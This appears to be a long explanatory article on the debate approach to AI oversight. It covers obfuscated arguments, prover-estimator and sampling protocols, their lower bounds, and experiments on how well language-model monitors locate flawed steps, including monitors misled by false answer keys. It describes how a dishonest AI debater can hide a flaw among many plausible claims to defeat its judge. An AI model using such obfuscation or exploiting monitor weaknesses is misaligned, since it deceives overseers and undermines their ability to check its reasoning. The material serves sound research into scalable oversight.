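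In each round of a debate, both sides answered a question and supported their answers with a few smaller questions and answers. They could object to each other's answers, and one disputed answer became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater who wanted to choose where the debate went next had to give up a small part of their score. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast, Barnes explained that an honest debater can do this several times, because following the opponent's mistake to the end wins the debate and makes up for the lost points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake.

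This works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is, and Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often prevent that. The dishonest debater builds a long argument from many plausible claims, so that each one is only slightly doubtful. Barnes and Christiano wrote such arguments for the iceberg, train and ball questions, and as far as they could tell, the same was possible for every physics question they were studying. The early branches gave no hint of which half contained the error, and they saw no way to find it except by checking every claim. A reader pointed out that in the ball argument, the honest debater suspected every part equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

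The evidence that these flaws are hard to find is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not shown robustly by experiment that the tactic works. They also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so a good physicist might have found some of them in a few hours.

### A number that both sides know is composite

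There is a much clearer example in arithmetic. A composite number is a whole number above 1 that isn't prime, and a quick test can show that a number is composite without revealing any of its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite. (Some composite numbers pass this simple test, but a refinement called the Miller–Rabin test catches them with near certainty.)

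Suppose a dishonest debater argues that 91 is prime. Any composite number has a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5. The debater claims that 91 has no factor from 2 to 3, none from 4 to 5, none from 6 to 7 and none from 8 to 9. If all four claims were true, 91 would be prime. But dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, and the remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime. At least one claim is therefore false, but the remainder does not show which one.

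Anyone can find that 7 divides 91 by trying the possible factors. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. An honest debater knows that one of these claims is wrong, but reliably identifying it in every round would mean factoring RSA-2048. If each round halves the remaining range, each correct choice gives one binary digit of a factor, and about a thousand correct choices in a row give the whole factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring is known, and that the security of RSA encryption depends on factoring being infeasible.

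The honest debater is therefore certain that there is an error but can't carry out the tests needed to find it. The error is a false claim about a range, and it looks exactly like the true claims. Testing whether a range contains a factor is too hard unless the range is very small, and a small range chosen at random would almost certainly not contain one. Checking whether each step follows from the last doesn't help either, because the conclusion does follow from the claims about the ranges.

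Barnes and colleagues describe a similar problem with counting. Suppose both debaters can count exactly only over short ranges, but know the total for one very long range. The dishonest debater adds 8 to the total and spreads the excess over the parts, where it is too small to distinguish from the error in the honest debater's estimates. Each time the honest debater picks a half at random to dispute, about half of the remaining excess falls outside it. After three rounds the disputed range contains an excess of only about 1, and after ten the chance that it contains any is below 1%.

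### Why the judge can't tell the difference

An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest opponent can then claim to know that it contains a mistake, but not where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one debater say it is probably free of errors and the other say it probably isn't. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one.

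Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The table assumes the judge initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as to have the stated number of flaws.

| Flaws, if the argument is unsound | Steps checked at random | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance that the argument is sound if the judge finds none |
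|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 990 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 20 | 88% | 89% |

A single flaw can ruin a long argument, so a judge who checks 20 steps and finds no error has learned almost nothing about whether the argument is sound. To be 99% confident of catching a single flaw, the judge would have to check nearly every step. Debate was supposed to do better than random checking because the honest debater would direct the judge to the flaw, but an honest debater who can't find the flaw can only choose a step at random.

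The rules did let the honest debater express this kind of doubt. For two claims, A and B, that can't both be true, a debater could give A a 50% chance and B a 0% chance if A is true. Over many rounds, though, this leads to a claim that one debater calls certain and the other calls very likely, so the judge has to decide between two almost equal probabilities.

Honest arguments led to similarly fine distinctions. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for the correct answers to two of the physics questions. The trees had around 30 nodes when less than half expanded. The largest disagreement at the leaves, which are the claims the judge would decide directly, was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even that confidence may not be enough. If a finished tree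 had 60 necessary steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, the whole argument would have only a 55% chance of being sound. Raising that to 90% would take about 99.8% confidence in each step.

Barnes and Christiano also thought the honest debater would probably lose the iceberg debate if the judge ruled on one particular node of the honest argument. The debater would have to rewrite part of that argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air, which is missing from neorich's argument.

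### Recognizing an obfuscated argument by its form

One possible remedy is to ban arguments that look obfuscated. This might work for the factoring example, in which the dishonest debater lists ranges and gives no reason to believe any claim about them. The physics arguments are harder to tell apart from honest ones. They are long, and one error can invalidate them, but the same is true of the honest trees. They also don't reflect how the debater reached the answer, but honest arguments often don't either. An expert may see an answer by intuition and then have to construct a completely different argument for a judge who lacks that intuition. Proofs that mathematicians wrongly accepted for years, such as Kapranov and Voevodsky's, also looked like ordinary proofs.

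A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicions may be hard to defend. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. Barnes told Filan that a complicated argument about mechanics might look fishy if a simpler one about energy was available, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Judges usually won't know what a reasonable argument looks like either, since debate is meant for subjects they don't understand.

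### Showing that a flaw would be findable

If an honest debater could show that any flaw in an argument would be easy to find, the opponent's failure to find one would be evidence for the argument. This seems feasible in the factoring example. A proof that the primality test works is fairly short, so an opponent who claims that it contains a mistake should be able to point the mistake out. Finding a factor of a 617-digit number is notoriously hard, so an honest debater's failure to name one shows very little. For this reason Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example itself to defeat debate.

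In other cases, flaws may not be easy to find even in a good argument, or the honest debater may not know whether they are easy to find. The debater may also know from long experience that they are easy to find but be unable to convince the judge. A related difficulty arises in the debate about the pipes, where the perpetual motion argument is simple and strong, and a judge might well prefer it to the one based on Bernoulli's principle. But the judge would then be comparing the overall strength of two physics arguments, when debate was meant to let the judge decide one small claim.

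*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether the opponent can solve problems of the kind the argument depends on. In the factoring case, Bob secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because Bob knows the factors, he can prove a false answer wrong and win the debate. If the copy keeps answering correctly, he has to find an error in Alice's original argument.

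To do this, Bob has to be able to create a problem together with its solution, and Alice must not be able to distinguish his problem from those in her own argument. Some problems don't allow this, such as finding an input to a cryptographic hash function that produces a particular kind of output. Anyone can check a proposed solution, but making up such a problem with a known solution can be as hard as solving one. Another objection in the discussion of the post was that Alice could admit that she can't solve Bob's problem. That would count against her only if his problem was about as hard as hers, and the person who replied conceded that nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful way. It is even harder to see how Bob could invent a new claim about icebergs that was as confusing as Alice's and whose answer only he knew.

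### Trusting only short or redundant arguments

The remaining option is to trust an argument only when random checks would probably find an error if its conclusion were false. The argument must be short enough for the checks to cover most of it, or redundant enough that its conclusion could be false only if many of its claims were also false.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of redundancy. Suppose a claim counts as established if most of the papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers do. If the claim isn't established, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks ten of the 66 at random, he has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one. If Alice says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to reverse the result, and ten checks would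 have only a 20% chance of finding it. To be sure, Bob would have to check all 50.

Li and colleagues also prove that no clever choice of questions can avoid this cost when a debate has several levels. Suppose that the best way of picking a subclaim has a 1 in ρ chance of hitting a false one at each level, and that there are d levels. Finding a flaw with reasonable probability then takes a number of queries proportional to at least

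ρᵈ

For five levels like the one with 66 papers, where ρ is about 4, this figure is roughly 1,000. With 50 out of 99 papers at each level, ρ is 50 and the figure is over 300 million. The proof assumes, as all theoretical work on debate has so far, that debaters can learn about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time.

Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that relies on rough human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. This seems right for a survey of medical studies, but it would also rule out most long proofs and many practical plans in which every part has to work. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or redundant enough to check in this way.

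### What the debaters' computing power allows

The results about PSPACE and NEXP need debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that it was "overly optimistic" to hope that real AI systems, though limited, would have learned shortcuts and could spell out only the disputed parts for the judge. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the same amount.

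If the debaters work in polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in MA, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time computer that uses random numbers can check a written proof with a small chance of error. Researchers believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE. An argument within this limit may still be far too long for an unaided person to check. But Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters have enough computing power to check every step, they could just write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate human judges look for errors.

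*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method, showing that a debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to an argument by a single prover with the same guarantees. Intuitively, anyone able to run such an opponent could make it part of the checking procedure. The opponent may still save much human effort, but it doesn't make a new class of problems checkable.

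This limit matters because an expert can be rightly confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. The same is probably true of a model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data. Barnes told Filan that a debater could in principle defend such a rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the data and inviting the opponent to challenge either figure. But in practice, neither debater would remember the figures.

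### How general the problem is

Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy in a debate might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create such situations on purpose while arguing in ordinary language about ordinary physics. They expect a similar problem in iterated amplification, a related method in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. A model might choose smaller questions that it can't answer, and the overseer couldn't always tell without going through the entire tree of questions.

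*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that an honest debater facing such an argument "can do no better than random guessing". Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human experiments and that training may tend towards it in some settings. The experiments support this only weakly, since the people who wrote the arguments were deliberately looking for ways to break the rules. But training also rewards a debater for any tactic that wins.

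The problem may be less common than the factoring example suggests. In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many claims without contradicting itself. This is easy with ranges of numbers but may be hard in many other subjects, and it may be possible to recognize which ones.

The reply was that weak forms are probably common. For example, when asked for the best bridge design, Alice may give the best one she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can often expose this if he has more computing power, so the organizers could run the debate twice, giving each side the advantage in turn, and see whether the result changes. Extra computing power doesn't help with RSA-2048, because there are almost no intermediate results to find between knowing that a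 factor exists and having it. A general solution would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with special structure that the honest side can use.

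## Debate rules that do not need the flaw to be found

In earlier forms of debate, Bob had to point to the flaw in Alice's argument. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025, he only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, she is unlikely to find such a mistake.

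A lot depends on whether this works, because the safety case by Buhl and colleagues lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

### Prover-estimator debate

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
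2. She divides the claim into subclaims, with an agreed rule for computing the claim's truth from theirs.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true. A trusted random draw then marks it true or false with that probability, and Bob can take the result into account when he comes to the next subclaim.
4. The judge applies the rule to the drawn answers. Let R be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and let p be Bob's earlier probability for it. If Alice said "too low", she gains R − p. If she said "too high", she gains p − R. If she said "about right", she gains nothing.
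5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the claim directly, and R is their verdict. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round.

Suppose Alice says that a number is prime because it has no factor in any of 100 ranges. Both debaters know that one range contains a factor, but not which one. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each range a 99% chance of having no factor. Alice picks a range and says that 99% is too low. She is right 99 times out of 100 and gains 0.01 each time. The other time, she picks the range with the factor and loses 0.99, so her average gain is zero.

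If there are q subclaims, Bob's error about a true subclaim is only 1/q. If Alice splits that subclaim into q more in the same way, his error falls to 1/q². She earns little because her reward depends on the size of his error, and she can't find a large one.

Bob's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If he treated the 100 ranges as independent, they would all come out clear 37% of the time, and Alice could gain by saying that his probability of 0 for the main claim was too low. He avoids this by making each range's probability depend on the earlier draws. He gives the first range a 1 in 100 chance of containing the factor, the second a 1 in 99 chance if the first was clear, and so on, so that exactly one range always comes out as containing the factor.

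*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the programmer may not know either. The reviewer can still reasonably give it a low chance of working.

### Stability and an error in the first version

Bob can also use this strategy against an honest argument. Suppose the number is prime and Alice knows that all 100 ranges are clear. If Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each range a 99% chance of being clear, he is completely wrong about the main claim but only 1% wrong about any range. If each range is then divided into 100 parts in the same way, he is only 0.01% wrong about any part, and his penalty would be tiny if a person judged one.

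The protocol therefore needs arguments in which a large error about a claim forces a fairly large error about at least one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. In the revised version of their paper, a decomposition is ρ-stable if it meets the following condition:

If no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, the claim's probability is off by at most ρε.

For the 100 ranges, ρ is 100, because 1% errors can add up to complete certainty in the wrong answer. ρ is much lower when the claim needs only a majority. In the example where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the result reverses only if at least 17 of them fail, so a 1% error about each paper can produce at most about a 4% error about the claim. Adams and Levine did the same arithmetic for a telephone survey in which some reports were wrong.

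The main theorem in the first version of the paper had an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues traced to the definition of stability and corrected in July 2026. The old definition considered only estimates in which every probability was close to the truth regardless of the earlier draws, and it required the error in the claim to be smaller than the errors in the subclaims. A claim about a majority seems to meet this requirement easily, since separate 1% errors about 66 papers will almost never reverse the majority.

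But Bob can make the errors occur together by giving a 4% chance that 17 of the 66 papers all fail, without saying which 17. Each paper then has only about a 1% chance of failing, but the claim has a 4% chance of being false. The old definition excludes estimates like this because once several papers have failed, Bob's probabilities for the rest are far from the truth. The new definition includes them because it depends only on each subclaim's overall probability, however the errors are related, and it allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ.

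An honest debater can sometimes make an unstable argument stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each step and going with the majority. John von Neumann used the same idea to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the debate does not check that the evidence is independent. If people misjudge every piece in the same way, the majority will be wrong and the debate will still support it. Someone has to establish independence by other means, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to do that in general.

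### What the theorem guarantees

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, which is just enough that Bob does not gain by lying about a stable argument. Suppose Alice correctly says that a majority of the 99 papers support a claim, there is one round of division, and ρ is 4. Before the round, a random draw marks the main claim true with the probability Bob gave it, and false otherwise. Alice gets 1/16 if the result matches her answer. The stake is 1/4 when the judge compares Bob's probabilities for the papers with his probability for the main claim, and 1 when a person judges a single paper.

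| What Bob does | Opening draw | Comparison | Person's verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives the main claim 20%, then tells the truth about the papers | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Gives the main claim 20%, then gives matching probabilities for the papers | 0.0125 | 0 | At least 0.2 | At least 0.2125 |

Bob does best by telling the truth, because he can't get away with a lie about the majority by also lying about the papers. To be 80 percentage points wrong about the majority, he has to be at least 20 points wrong about some paper, where the stake is four times as high.

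This is the completeness half of the theorem, which says that an honest prover does well. It applies to questions for which a stable decomposition exists and Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it. The soundness half says that a dishonest prover does badly. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can hold her average reward down to roughly what her share of correct answers would earn. If the debate has d levels of division, the two halves are

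average reward of an honest Alice ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

average reward of any Alice ≤ P(her answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Soundness doesn't require stability. An Alice who makes unstable arguments out of subclaims that nobody can evaluate still can't beat this limit.

The proof gives Bob a circuit whose size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

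where n is the length of the question, and each gate may consult Alice's own strategy. This figure doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, so Bob never has to factor a large number. But it grows very quickly with q, because Bob has to keep track of a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, and with 99 it has 90 digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep q fixed as the questions get longer. The margin η also has to be well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ to be of any use, so the cost rises with depth as well.

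The proof shows that such a Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him. His probabilities start out uniform. If there is a test by which Alice could tell them apart from the true answers, they are adjusted, and this repeats until no such test is left. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The hope is that training would find a good Bob anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, since his strategy is a response to hers.

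### Sampling subclaims by weight

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments, in which Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must imply her answer to the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, she loses.
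3. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

At the last level, a person judges the subclaim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

The calculation uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would reverse the result if all of them were wrong. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. The smallest possible sum is the fractional block sensitivity. It turns out to equal the smallest ρ for which the decomposition is ρ-stable, so Li and colleagues use the same letter. (The weights are a fractional version of the hitting sets used to diagnose faulty machines, with sensitive blocks in place of conflict sets.)

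Bob picks each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice is wrong about the claim, some of her answers about the subclaims must be wrong too, and correcting them all would reverse the result. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block with a total weight of at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one of them, even if he doesn't suspect any of them.

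In the example of 99 papers, with 66 claimed to support the majority, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim is false, each random check has at least about a 26% chance of catching a false subclaim. If all 99 subclaims have to be true, each one is a sensitive block on its own and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 99 and the chance may be only 1 in 99.

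The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the conclusion depends on one definition being right as well as on the majority of papers. The definition gets a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers still gets 1/17, so ρ is about 4.9. Bob then checks the definition about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2%. If he chose evenly among the 67 subclaims, he would catch a wrong definition only 1.5% of the time.

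With several levels, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at each one, so his overall chance is the product of his chances at each level. The table rounds ρ up to 4 for the majority.

| Rule at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a false claim, one level | Three levels | Debates for a 95% chance of catching it, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 claimed true | 4 | At least 1 in 4 | At least 1 in 64 | 190 |
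| All 99 must be true | 99 | May be 1 in 99 | May be 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

Each argument has 970,299 subclaims at the bottom level. If the argument is decided by majority, 190 human verdicts are enough. If every subclaim has to be true, repeating the debate takes more verdicts than checking the whole argument once.

The guarantee holds for each question, whatever Alice does and however powerful she is. If Alice is right, has a decomposition within the limit and knows the answers, she wins every time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, which Li and colleagues expect to make training harder.

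These results treat the person's verdict as correct by definition. If the person were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. The organizers would have to tolerate a few losses, so they would need more debates to tell her apart from a dishonest Alice.

### The lower bound

The limit of about ρᵈ queries that Li and colleagues proved means that no protocol of this kind can do much better. To state it exactly, take an argument with d levels in which every division has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Suppose a checker asks people at most m questions about it. Then there is an alternative set of human judgements that makes the conclusion false but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

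m/ρᵈ

A checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time in either case must therefore ask at least 0.8ρᵈ questions. With three levels, that is 52 questions if ρ is 4 and about 776,000 if ρ is 99.

The proof shows that however the checker spreads its questions over the bottom of the tree, some set of answers receives at most a 1/ρᵈ share of them and would reverse the conclusion if every answer in the set were wrong. If the errors are in that set, the checker will notice a difference only if it happens to ask about one of those answers. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help, questions Alice at length and chooses each question based on the answers so far.

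The bound holds only because the checker has to ask for human judgements one at a time.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

One wrong gate can reverse the result of a calculation with a million logic gates, yet a checker can verify the calculation by reading only a few bits of a proof. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and others proved the PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs. Under the theorem, a prover can rewrite any proof that a computer can check in polynomial time so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time.

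The rewriting spreads any error across the whole proof. Each gate's rule is an equation. For an AND gate, the output equals the product of the two inputs. Suppose the checker selects gates at random, including each with a 50% chance, and tests whether the number of broken equations among them is odd. If exactly one equation is broken, the number is odd whenever the selection includes it, which is half the time. The chance is the same if more equations are broken. Even with a single faulty gate among a million, ten random selections would therefore all miss the error only once in 1,024 attempts.

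The checker can't count broken equations without reading all the gates, so the prover computes the sums in advance. In a simple version, the proof is a table of sums of gate values and sums of products of pairs of values, and the checker can look up a few entries to find the answer for any selection. The checker also tests whether the table is consistent, for example by checking that the entries for two sums add up to the entry for their total. This table would be far too long for a real calculation, so the theorem relies on more compact encodings.

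All of this requires equations for the steps. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem fails once a computation can consult a black box such as human judgement. There is no known equation for whether a person would find a study flawed. To learn whether an odd number of 50 studies are flawed, someone has to judge all 50, so the prover can't spread one wrong judgement over many easily checked sums.

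Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that methods with a single prover face the same limit. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being correct, the checker has to verify every answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this when the answers are values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so changing one value on a line while keeping it straight means changing nearly all the others. Low-degree polynomials behave similarly, so the checker needs only one answer from the black box. Any database can be put in this form, but nobody knows how to do it for human judgement.

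Li and colleagues think it implausible to adapt such methods to human judgement, because doing so would essentially require reading the code behind people's judgements. A prover could use the code of a neural network trained to predict those judgements, but a proof about the network would show only what it predicts. The checker would still need to know whether people would agree with the predictions.

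Similar algebra could also make prover-estimator debate look more widely applicable than it is. In the discussion of the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving explained that this is why Alice must know the answer to every subclaim. Without that requirement, she could rewrite any argument using polynomials and get plenty of independent evidence for each step, but that evidence might consist of claims she couldn't evaluate.

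### Objections and replies

Barnes objected in the same discussion that the original definition of stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The revised definition allows some accumulation but doesn't help long proofs much. If we divide a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times, each division has a ρ of only 2, but these multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so finding one faulty step by sampling still takes about as many checks as there are steps.

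Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because debaters still gain nothing by arguing dishonestly. Some unstable arguments can also be checked in other ways. If Alice can write out a proof in full, a proof assistant or doubly-efficient debate can check it. A programmer can supply enough tests that the case for a piece of code doesn't depend on any one of them. But these methods don't work for an argument that rests on human judgement, depends on every step and is too long to write out.

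Another objection is that the prover-estimator theorem limits Alice's average reward over many questions, so her score in one debate is weak evidence about whether she was right in that debate. Such a limit may be good enough for training, where the aim is to reward honesty overall, but not for someone deciding whether to trust one important plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, nevertheless obtained a guarantee for each question, though using it on a single question takes many repeated debates.

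The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens in prover-estimator debate if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes they have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't counter. The protocol by Li and colleagues avoids this problem because Bob chooses at random where the debate goes next, and Alice has no say in it.

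Neither protocol protects against judges who are wrong in a predictable way. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined people who always find a claim less probable when it is worded negatively. Alice, who writes the subclaims, could exploit this. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big problem. It would lead to wrong conclusions even if people judged every subclaim in the tree, so a better way of choosing subclaims can't fix it by itself.

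Barnes admired the technical work but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a serious problem, and thought "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked why people who already knew about the problem shouldn't be more optimistic, now that it affected only completeness. Barnes replied that it had always been a problem of completeness. A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated is already safe from dishonest ones, but cannot accept an honest argument that looks the same.

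Barnes seems right about this. The 100 ranges get almost the same treatment whether the number is prime or composite, and the lower bound shows that sampling human judgements more cleverly won't separate the two cases. The protocols still improve on a judge's vague suspicion of long arguments, because ρ indicates which arguments the judge can trust and how much checking they need.

One of Barnes's two remaining hopes is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument instead. The debaters in the physics debates might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. There are probably exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without example translations and can't explain how it arrives at a sentence's meaning.

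The other hope is a protocol that reveals whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. They would know in a proof about primality testing, but not in the factoring example. A judge who could recognize this difference could reasonably trust some long arguments that depend on every step.

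## How well language models name the faulty step

A debater that overlooks ordinary mistakes will lose debates even when nobody has obfuscated the argument. Several groups have tested how well language models find such mistakes by giving them written solutions and asking them to identify the first false step.

### Hard physics questions, with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues took their 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that are hard for AI systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question, producing the 237 solutions and all the errors in them. Of these solutions, 130 had the right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

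Eight language models, acting as monitors, then read each solution once without the correct answer and once with it. Each time, they reported the first false step if they saw one. Having the answer raised their average balanced accuracy at detecting an error from 0.637 to 0.796. But the share of the 107 flawed solutions in which they named the exact step rose only from 0.261 to 0.379.

| Where the monitors placed the first error | Without the answer | With the answer |
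|---|---|---|
| Before the true first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On the right step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| After the true first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Nowhere | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Giving the monitors the answer mainly made them flag more of the flawed solutions. When they flagged one, they named the right step about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. With the answer, more of their flags fell after the true error. That would make sense if the monitors were working backwards from the wrong answer, though the experiment doesn't establish that they were. Counting a neighbouring step as correct raised the score without the answer by 11 percentage points, but it would have raised the score of randomly placed flags by 14, so the near misses aren't evidence that the monitors had almost found the error.

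Much of the improvement in detection came from comparing the solution's final answer with the correct one. Showing models the correct answer raised the share they flagged by 30 percentage points on the 83 solutions with wrong answers, but lowered it by 8 points on the 24 that reached the right answer through a false step, a drop that could be chance. The small model Qwen3-32B was barely better than guessing without the correct answer, but with it flagged 96% of the wrong-answer solutions, almost matching the 99% flagged by Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5.

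The averages cover monitors that vary widely. Without the answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones. The strongest models can probably locate errors much better than the average of 0.261.

The monitors' accuracy also depended on the order in which they saw things. When they read a solution one step at a time, without seeing later steps, they named the exact faulty step in only 20% of flawed solutions. They did best, at 42%, when they gave a verdict, then saw the correct answer and could revise. This seems the most sensible way to use an answer key, and it also leaves a first verdict that the key can't have influenced.

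Some of the monitors' apparent mistakes reflect disagreement about where the first error is. In the pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time. For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all of them by arguing with each other. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the two models and the final label all agreed, the monitors named the right step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it. Those were probably the clearest errors, so these figures may overstate the monitors' accuracy.

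### When the answer key is wrong

Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They used corrected answers in the tests above. To see how wrong reference answers would affect the monitors, they then gave seven of them false answers and said these answers were known to be correct.

In one experiment, monitors checked 82 solutions with wrong answers and were told that each solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. With no answer, the monitors had named exactly the right step in 177 cases. They passed the same solution in 98 of those cases when given the matching false answer, but in only two when given the true answer. Stronger models were also affected.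 Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given the matching false answer.

The other experiment used 50 sound solutions. With each one, the monitors saw a wrong answer from another model, again labelled as correct, which made the solution's right answer look wrong. The share of solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a sound step inside the solution rather than its conclusion.

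If the key is reliable, it is good evidence that the argument contains an error, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. The instructions may have encouraged the monitor to make up a faulty step, because they asked for a step number and had no option for an error that the monitor couldn't locate.

If a model has seen a doubtful refutation and then finds a specific fault in the argument, the finding is weak evidence that the refutation is right. A better test would be to show the suspect step to a model that hasn't seen the refutation and ask whether the step is true.

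### Why an error becomes visible late

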